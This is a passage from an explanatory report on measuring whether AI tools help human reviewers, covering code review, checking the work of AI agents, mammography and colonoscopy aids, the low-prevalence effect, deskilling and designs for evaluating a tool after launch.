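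### Better discrimination or more flags?

A reviewer can catch more violations by getting better at recognising them or just by flagging more items. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer some evidence of a violation, and that the reviewer flags items whose evidence exceeds a threshold. In the model, the evidence from acceptable items and the evidence from violations follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for violations centred at a higher value.

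Let H be sensitivity and F the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who is guessing. c is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before flagging anything, and a negative c means that the reviewer flags readily.

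| | Violations caught (H) | False alarms (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | 10% | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| With the tool | 80% | 17% | 0.84 | −0.95 | 1.8 | 0.06 |

With the tool, the reviewer flags more violations and more acceptable items, but is no better at telling them apart. The share of violations missed falls by a third, from 30% to 20%. With 100 violations among 10,000 items, that means ten more catches and 693 more false alarms. The organisation might have got the same result by asking unaided reviewers to flag anything doubtful. The drop in missed violations therefore isn't evidence of better judgement, though the extra false alarms could still be worth accepting if a missed violation does enough harm.

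In the default-judgment study, by contrast, participants do seem to have judged better with the tool. The pooled counts give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9 without the tool and 2.6 with it, while response bias (c) stays at about 0.3. However, these figures combine seven quite different requirements.

d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved, if the evidence from violations varies more than the evidence from acceptable items. Asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision helps check for this, because each confidence level acts as a different threshold. The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches every violation or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count.

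The method often doesn't fit code review. A reviewer can comment on any line for any reason, so there is no fixed number of acceptable items from which to calculate a false alarm rate. Studies of code review tools usually count the defects that reviewers find and separately assess whether the remaining comments are useful.

### Where reviewers look

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small Java and Python programs with planted defects, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. The developers completed 72 reviews: 24 unaided, 24 starting from a review written by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a perfect review. The researchers had written the perfect reviews to point out every planted defect, but told the developers that an automated tool had produced them.

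| | Unaided | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Review time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Review time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews pointed out 42% of the planted defects on average. If developers had accepted all of those and still found half of the rest, they would have found 71% (42% + ½ × 58%). Instead, they found 50%, the same as without the tool, and very few of these were defects GPT-4 had missed.

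Part of the shortfall could be because GPT-4 mostly caught defects that people would have caught anyway. But the developers who started from its reviews also seem to have searched less widely. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked unaided. Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had flagged.

This narrowed attention resembles over-reliance, but the usual measures can miss it because the tool makes no recommendation about the lines it ignores. For example, developers kept 89% of GPT-4's comments, which would look like a success to an evaluator who measured nothing else. To detect narrowed attention, a study has to include defects that the tool misses and compare how often assisted and unaided reviewers find them.

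Developers with GPT-4's reviews reported more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two other developers rated the planted defects 2.2 on average and the additional issues from GPT-4 1.6. GPT-4 missed serious defects, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

Even the perfect reviews didn't save time, probably because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the tool slowed people down. The odds of finding a planted defect were almost the same with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to double. For a defect that an unaided reviewer has a 50% chance of finding, that means a chance of anywhere from 33% to 66% with the tool. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the model doesn't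 account for repeated reviews by the same developer.

### Newer evidence on code review

Review tools have improved a lot since GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. On open-source code, the best tool they tested in February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs within its top five comments, and the best tool in July caught 71.9%. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on one company's private code, where recognising a bug more often required knowing the wider project.

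Some of the bugs in this benchmark got past the original review, and people found them only after the change was merged. The best tool caught 64.2% of these bugs. This suggests that current tools can find a lot of what human reviewers miss, which is more useful than finding bugs the reviewers already catch. But people using the tool might ignore a correct comment, or stop looking for bugs it didn't mention.

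Trials with people have mostly measured time, with mixed results. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant shortened reviews. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reductions as 23% per code change and 40% per line of code. The experiment was designed to measure review time, and shorter reviews could mean that the engineers checked faster or that they checked less.

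*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024. The tool read reviewers' comments and drafted code to fix the problems they raised, but didn't look for defects itself. Reviewers who saw these drafts spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as the author's. The slowdown disappeared when the team hid the drafts from reviewers unless they clicked to see them.

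*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use AI.

None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to use a current tool and counted the serious defects they missed, so they neither confirm nor overturn the main result from Tufano and colleagues. If that trial were repeated with a 2026 tool, the assisted group would probably find more defects, simply because the tool's reviews would contain more of them. But the tool may still narrow reviewers' attention. Developers who started from a perfect review also concentrated on the places it mentioned, and reviewers have less reason to search elsewhere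 as the tool gets better.

### Checking the work of AI agents

People who check an AI agent's work usually get a record of what the agent did, often with the agent's own summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research with an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants.

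In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can make mistakes while carrying out a plan that looks sensible.

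For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements, with a tick, question mark or cross beside each one and links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the new display and four with the agent's ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
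|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and were more confident about their misses with the new one. They caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but this could be chance because there were so few participants. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is only slightly stronger, since the 95% interval just excludes zero.

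The way the researchers filled in the display may explain the result. They wrote the ticks and notes by hand but followed the agent's own record, so an unmet requirement got a green tick if the record listed it as met. The display made the agent's account easier to read without giving participants any independent reason to doubt it. It's therefore worth asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision and averaging their answers separately for right and wrong decisions. A tool that raises confidence equally in both kinds of decision may discourage people from asking for a second opinion when they need one.

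A more active tool had a much larger effect. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested an "audit agent" that answers questions about research done by other AI agents and finds the supporting evidence in their code and records. The researchers took an AI-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations and inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the work behind it. Eight reviewers then had an hour each to look for problems. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the research records and the audit agent.

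Reviewers with the audit agent found 3.5 of the inserted errors on average, compared with 0.25 for reviewers without it. The group with the agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched an inserted error. The other group reported 21, of which 1 matched. The rest weren't necessarily false alarms, because an AI-written paper may contain other mistakes. One reviewer also corrected the agent, which withdrew its claim of a statistical inconsistency after the reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure.

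The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison exaggerates what the audit agent contributed. Only the assisted group had the research records, and some of the inserted errors may have contradicted only those records. The researchers also barred the other group from using any AI, although many reviewers would normally have a chatbot or coding agent available. Even with the audit agent, reviewers still missed about 90% of the inserted errors.

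The study also can't show what the reviewers added, because the audit agent didn't review the same paper alone. In a separate test, the researchers falsified half of the claims in lists of 50 about a different project, and the agent checked them with an F1 score of 0.965. Picking out false claims from a list is easier than finding errors in a whole paper, but with a score that high, the agent might have found more of the 36 errors without a person directing it.

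### Better than the person, or better than the tool?

Assisted reviewers often look worse when compared with the tool alone than when compared with unaided reviewers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of person or AI alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do.

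The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI did, the combination was 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI on average. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was more accurate than people, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. A similar experiment used photographs of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time in both experiments, but on the birds, people were right about 81% of the time alone and about 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

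These averages need some care because the researchers identified the better performer from each experiment's own results. This slightly favours that baseline, since whichever side got lucky is more likely to look better. The experiments also predate current models, but the same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI found the same pattern, so the problem has persisted despite a large improvement in the technology.

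For a combination to beat both of its parts, the reviewer has to know something that the tool's recommendation doesn't already reflect. This is called complementarity, and Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, define its value as a difference between two best cases:

complementary value = (best expected result using the recommendation and the extra information) − (best expected result using the recommendation alone)

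Suppose a tool gives 100 posts the same score, and 40 of them are violations. If a missed violation and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy based on the score alone is to clear all 100, which makes 40 mistakes. Suppose a moderator can also see that 50 of the posts quote abuse to criticise it. Only 5 of those are violations, compared with 35 of the other 50. Clearing the first group misses 5 violations and removing the second causes 15 false alarms, so using the context reduces the total from 40 mistakes to 20. If the tool's score had already taken this context into account, seeing it would not help the moderator make fewer mistakes.

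That is the most a moderator could gain, and people may not achieve it. Dividing the work might help. Jain and colleagues found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one.

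Testing whether assisted reviewers do better than unaided reviewers is separate from testing whether they do better than the tool alone, because the two comparisons inform different practical choices. If an organisation has to keep a person in charge of every decision, for legal or safety reasons, it can only choose between assisted and unaided review. The tool then only has to make reviewers better, even if it might score higher on its own.

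If the organisation is free to let the tool decide, it also needs to compare assisted reviewers with the tool alone. Suppose unaided reviewers miss 30% of violations, assisted reviewers miss 20%, and the tool alone misses 15%, all with the same false alarm rate. The tool helps reviewers, but having them check every item costs money and misses more violations than using the tool alone. Their time might be better spent on items where the tool's confidence is low, or on auditing its decisions.

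The answer can also depend on which mistakes the evaluator counts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Whether adding a person is worthwhile therefore depends on how much time a false alarm wastes.

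## Do the results of a user study hold in daily work?

A user study measures the gap between assisted and unaided review under the study's conditions. Daily work differs from those conditions in many ways, but not all of them change the gap. If tiredness lowers reviewers' sensitivity by 10 points both with and without the tool, the tool's benefit stays the same. The study's estimate is wrong for daily work when a difference affects one kind of review more than the other, so an evaluator has to work out whether each difference favours assisted or unaided review.

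### When violations are rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage images and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

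Low prevalence also seems to affect experts at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months, which raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

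Besides the change in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment. They raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the session and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. The signal detection formulas give a threshold (c) of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists flagged cases more readily when cancer was common. Discrimination (d′) rose from about 1.4 in the clinic to 1.8 in the session, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure of that increase.

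Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, and their threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies found the largest shifts. Few experiments tested prevalence below 1%. The shift was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Most reviewers never get that feedback, so the effect may be smaller for them than in laboratory experiments.

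The rarity of each kind of violation matters as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if 5% of the items in a moderation queue are violations, a moderator may see some types of abuse only once a year.

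Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets did no better than having two people screen each case.

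Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses, which people could correct when given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses mainly to drifting attention. An undo button might help with hasty responses, and it would be easy for a review team to try.

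### Studies where half the items are violations

Many user studies make violations far more common than they are in daily work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four displays for people who approve or reject an AI agent's actions. Each of the 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests with a conventional prompt, 33% with a full log of the agent's steps, and 24% with a display that connected those steps to their consequence. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

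A person who approves an agent's actions all day might see one forbidden request in a thousand. They would probably approve a larger share of forbidden requests than the volunteers did, whichever display they used. It's harder to predict how the gap between displays would change.

A high prevalence of violations in a study can bias the estimated benefit of a tool in either direction. Unaided reviewers are more alert when violations are common, so the tool has less to improve and looks less useful than it is. But the tool's flags are also more often correct. If a tool catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable items, 95% of its flags are correct when half the items are violations, but only 15% are correct when 1% of items are violations. Reviewers who learn that about five in six flags are wrong may start to dismiss them all, and this would not show up in a study where half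 the items are violations.

A practical compromise is to include extra violations in the main study and give a smaller group a long series of mostly acceptable items. The smaller group can show whether people keep opening the evidence behind each flag, though it won't produce a precise miss rate.

### The same readers in the laboratory and the clinic

Studies comparing radiologists' performance in the clinic and the laboratory have had conflicting results. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists re-read mammograms that they had already judged in the clinic. They had performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

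Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten Australian readers each re-read about 200 of their own past cases in a laboratory test. Overall accuracy tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, possibly because readers caught more cancers. Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found better performance in the clinic because readers had images or computer assistance there that they didn't have in the laboratory.

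The researchers' choice of cases may also explain part of their result. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed. A reader who normally catches 75% of cancers would have a clinical score of 50% on such a set, and would probably do better on a second reading wherever it took place.

Readers' test answers agreed reasonably well with their clinical reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had the patient's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they didn't. When another group read the same set twice under identical conditions, agreement between each reader's two sets of answers was only 0.77. Giving reviewers the information they normally have therefore seems to matter more than recreating their usual workplace.

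None of these studies compared people with and without a tool in both settings. They are a good reason not to promise a manager the exact miss rate from a user study, but they don't show whether the tool's benefit would carry over to daily work.

### The history of computer-aided detection

One generation of mammography tools has already fallen short of its early promise. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided what to do about them.

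Early studies of computer-aided detection in mammography were promising. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) ran the software on old mammograms from women whose cancer was found later. In 115 cases, expert reviewers thought the earlier image had warranted a recall, and the software marked the cancer in 89 of them. In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, Freer and Ulissey (2001) followed 12,860 screenings at one practice. Radiologists found 41 cancers before looking at the software's marks and 49 after, an increase of almost 20%. In this sequential design, the radiologists knew they would see the marks before making a final decision, so their first readings may have been less careful than usual.

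Results from wider use were worse. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings barely changed.

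*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was nearly identical. Among radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Neither study was randomised, so the software may not have caused the lower sensitivity. But a benefit as large as the early studies suggested should have been visible in more than half a million mammograms.

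The rarity of missed cancers probably explains some of the disappointment. Suppose the software puts two false marks on each mammogram, and one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that the radiologist would miss and the software would mark. The radiologist then has to dismiss 2,000 false marks for every useful one. If one in four cases in a test set had such a cancer, the radiologist would have to dismiss only eight. The 89 marked cancers showed that the software could find cancers that people had missed, but not that a radiologist would believe the marks.

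Current tools are better at the task. They learn from large collections of images instead of relying on features engineers designed by hand. Many can also sort whole mammograms by risk, which doesn't depend on a radiologist responding to every mark. The evidence for them is also stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites the randomised MASAI trial, in which AI-supported screening caught more cancers without losing specificity.

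Colonoscopy tools still work more like the old software, marking possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points. In 17,604 procedures described in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, the rate was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it, a gain of only 2.2 points. The second comparison relies on statistical adjustment, so it may understate the benefit, but it would still be unwise to count on a gain of 8 points.

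### Practice, novelty, time pressure, fatigue and being observed

The table gives the most likely direction of each bias. Most of these directions are judgements, because few studies have varied one condition at a time.

| Condition | How a study usually differs from daily work | Likely error in the estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at the task | Participants are newer to it | Too high, if beginners need more help |
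| Practice with the tool | Participants have used it for an hour or less | Too low, if people later learn where it fails |
| Novelty | The tool is new and interesting | Too high, if people later stop reading its output carefully |
| Time pressure | There is more time per item | Too low for accuracy if unaided reviewers would rush, but too high if assisted reviewers would stop checking |
| Fatigue | Sessions are short | Too low, since the tool doesn't get tired |
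| Being observed | People know that someone will score them | Too high, if they check the tool's advice more carefully than usual |

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on practice. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more. Among doctors who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% when they got the tool. Among more experienced doctors, there was no detectable change (28.3% to 26.7%). A trial that recruited only the less experienced doctors would have overestimated how much the tool could help the others.

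Novelty and practice have opposite effects on a tool's benefit, and both effects change over time. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 colonoscopies after each centre introduced AI, to let doctors get used to it. A user study can also allow for these changes by running several sessions and comparing the tool's benefit in the first and the last. If the benefit is still changing in the last session, the average across sessions is a poor forecast of the benefit in daily work.

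An evaluator can test the effect of time pressure by giving a random half of the participants the real time limit, instead of giving everyone a longer one as in the default-judgment study.

The evidence on fatigue comes from ordinary work. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings of Norwegian mammograms by their position in a batch. Radiologists made fewer correct and false flags later in a batch, which looks more like a rising threshold for flagging than carelessness. A tool that keeps flagging at the same rate might help most at the end of a shift, but tired reviewers might also be quicker to accept whatever it recommends.

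Being observed is the hardest of these to remove. Evans and colleagues partly avoided it by planting cases in radiologists' real work, and no radiologist reported recognising one. They also argue that people try harder with real patients than in an experiment, so people may not always perform better than usual when observed.

### Do reviewers lose their unaided skill?

A user study lasts hours or weeks, so it can't show what happens to people who rely on a tool for months. Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

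The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main objection is that other things could have changed between the two periods. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the periods fell in different seasons. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but included more men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The researchers couldn't fully check the reasons for the procedures, because these were unknown for more than a third of patients. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a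 professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The drop also didn't show up in advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 of them per colonoscopy in both periods, though they were too rare to rule out a moderate decline. It would also be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a skill in three months. They may instead have become less attentive on days without the AI, which could be easier to reverse.

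Later evidence is more reassuring. In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away again and kept counting:

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was detectably better or worse after using AI than before it. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some gain, but it disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the odds runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. This rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall from 28% to about 23%. An editorial on a separate colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls its results reassuring.

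The Norwegian study could have missed a real loss of skill, though. It ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, and AI mainly helps doctors find small growths, so a habit of relying on AI to find them might not show up. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase, and the study had no comparison group. On balance, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that using AI makes people lose their skills.

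A loss of skill would also distort any later evaluation. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of violations before a tool arrives, and a year later they catch 75% with it and 62% without it. A comparison made that year would show a 13-point benefit, although the catch rate has risen only 5 points since before the tool arrived. The 13 points are a fair estimate of how far the catch rate would fall if the tool broke down tomorrow, but they overstate what the organisation gained by buying it.

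### What to keep measuring after launch

No user study can settle these questions in advance, so an organisation has to keep checking its reviewers after the tool goes live. The most direct check is to track the share of seeded violations that reviewers catch over time. Evans and colleagues suggest turning their method of planting known cases into a routine audit. The evaluator should report separate catch rates for seeded violations that the tool flags and ones that it clears. If reviewers are starting to rely on the tool too much, the rate for cleared violations will fall first, and an overall average could hide the drop.

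A monthly chart of the share of seeded violations that reviewers catch will mostly show noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75%, an organisation needs about 250 reviews of seeded violations before the change and 250 after it. A team that seeds 20 a week would need about three months of data from each period. Comparing each month with the last would produce many false alarms and could still miss a slow decline.

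Seeding violations into assisted work can't show whether reviewers could still do the job alone. Testing that requires regular sessions without the tool, on randomly chosen days or items. The Polish centres happened to have such sessions because a trial was already switching the AI on and off. The first unaided measurements have to be made before launch to provide a baseline. If the sessions use live items, someone can run the tool on them afterwards to catch what the reviewers missed.

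Ghanem argues that organisations should schedule unaided practice as a safety control instead of hoping that people stay competent. That seems sensible, but Ghanem gives no data on how much practice is enough. An organisation could start with a few hours a month and add more if the unaided catch rate falls.

The third check uses the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers reject. It means little until someone compares it with the tool's error rate, measured by a blind audit. If the tool is wrong on a share e of items and reviewers override a share o, then:

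- when e is larger than o, reviewers must be accepting wrong recommendations on at least e − o of all items;
- when o is larger than e, they must be rejecting correct ones on at least o − e.

In the default-judgment study, about 7% of the tool's recommendations were wrong. If court staff overrode only 2% of recommendations, at least 5% would be both wrong and accepted, which is about 70% of the tool's mistakes. An override rate of 7% would match the error rate, but staff could still be overriding correct recommendations and accepting wrong ones. Ruling that out requires an audit of individual decisions.

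Calculating the rates separately for flags and clearances also helps, because when violations are rare, most of a tool's mistakes may be false flags. Reviewers could reject all of those and have an override rate close to the error rate without ever questioning an item the tool cleared. The error rate needs measuring again whenever the supplier changes the model. Otherwise, when overrides fall from 7% to 3%, nobody can tell whether the tool improved or the reviewers stopped checking.

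## How can a live deployment be compared with work done without the tool?

Tracking reviewers after launch shows whether their work is getting better or worse, but not how they would have done without the tool. To estimate that, an evaluator needs unaided work for comparison. This work can come from an earlier period, a team that doesn't have the tool, or a random selection of current items reviewed without it, and each comparison depends on a different assumption.

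### Before and after

The simplest design compares the periods before and after launch, and assumes that nothing else relevant changed. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) used this design in the Capital Region of Denmark, which screened 60,751 women before introducing AI and 58,246 afterwards. The share of women with a detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, the share recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings.

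But the typical gap between screenings had also grown, from 845 days to 993, which gave cancers more time to become visible. The detection rate rose by 18% and the gap by 17.5%. If the number of detectable cancers grows in proportion to the gap, the AI may have contributed almost nothing to the rise in detection.

Other results count against that explanation. A longer gap should produce larger cancers, yet the share measuring 1 cm or less rose from 37% to 45%. A longer gap also wouldn't explain the fall in recalls. The AI probably did help, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much it helped.

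### Interrupted time series

Suppose average review time has been falling by 0.1 minutes a month for a year, from 10.0 minutes to 8.9, and a team then introduces a tool that has no effect on it. If the decline continues, review time averages 9.45 minutes in the year before launch and 8.25 in the year after. From a before-and-after comparison, the team would conclude that the tool cut review time by 13%.

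An interrupted time series avoids this by fitting a line to the monthly results and checking whether the line breaks at launch:

review time in month t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × after + β₃ × after × (months since launch)

"After" is 0 before launch and 1 from launch onward. β₁ is the trend before launch, β₂ is any sudden jump at launch, and β₃ is any change in the trend after it. In the example, β₂ and β₃ are both zero, which is correct.

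The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at launch. If the organisation rewrote its policy in the same week, the policy's effect would look like the tool's. Detecting seasonal patterns also takes at least a year of earlier data. Neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, so an ordinary regression will make the result look more certain than it is.

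### Difference-in-differences

A team that doesn't get the tool can show what would have happened anyway. Suppose a moderation service gives a tool to team A but not to team B, and blind audits measure both teams' missed-violation rates:

| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (gets the tool) | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| Team B (never has it) | 28% | 25% | −3 points |
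| Difference in changes | | | −5 points |

Team B improved by 3 points without the tool, perhaps because the posts got easier. If team A would also have improved by 3 points without the tool, its rate would have reached 27%. Its rate with the tool was 22%, so the estimated effect of the tool is −5 points.

The teams can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Earlier data can test this. Suppose that in the quarter before launch, team A's rate had fallen from 34% to 30% and team B's from 29% to 28%. The same calculation would then show an apparent 3-point benefit from a tool that neither team had. The assumption can also fail if managers give the tool to whichever team has just had its worst quarter. Part of a bad quarter is usually bad luck, so that team would probably have improved somewhat without the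 tool.

Whether two teams' trends are parallel can depend on the units. Suppose average review time falls from 20 minutes to 14 on team A, which has the tool, and from 10 to 8 on team B, which doesn't. If team A would have improved by the same number of minutes as team B without the tool, then the tool saved 4 minutes per review (6 − 2). But if team A would have improved by the same percentage, 20%, its average would have fallen to 16 minutes anyway, and the tool saved only 2. It's best to choose the units in advance and to pick a comparison team that starts at a similar level.

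The estimate also combines the sampling error of four rates. If each rate in the table came from 200 audited violations, the 95% interval would run from about −17 to +7 points. This interval doesn't account for anything that affects only one team, such as a new manager, so several teams on each side of the comparison are much better than one.

### Staggered rollout in random order

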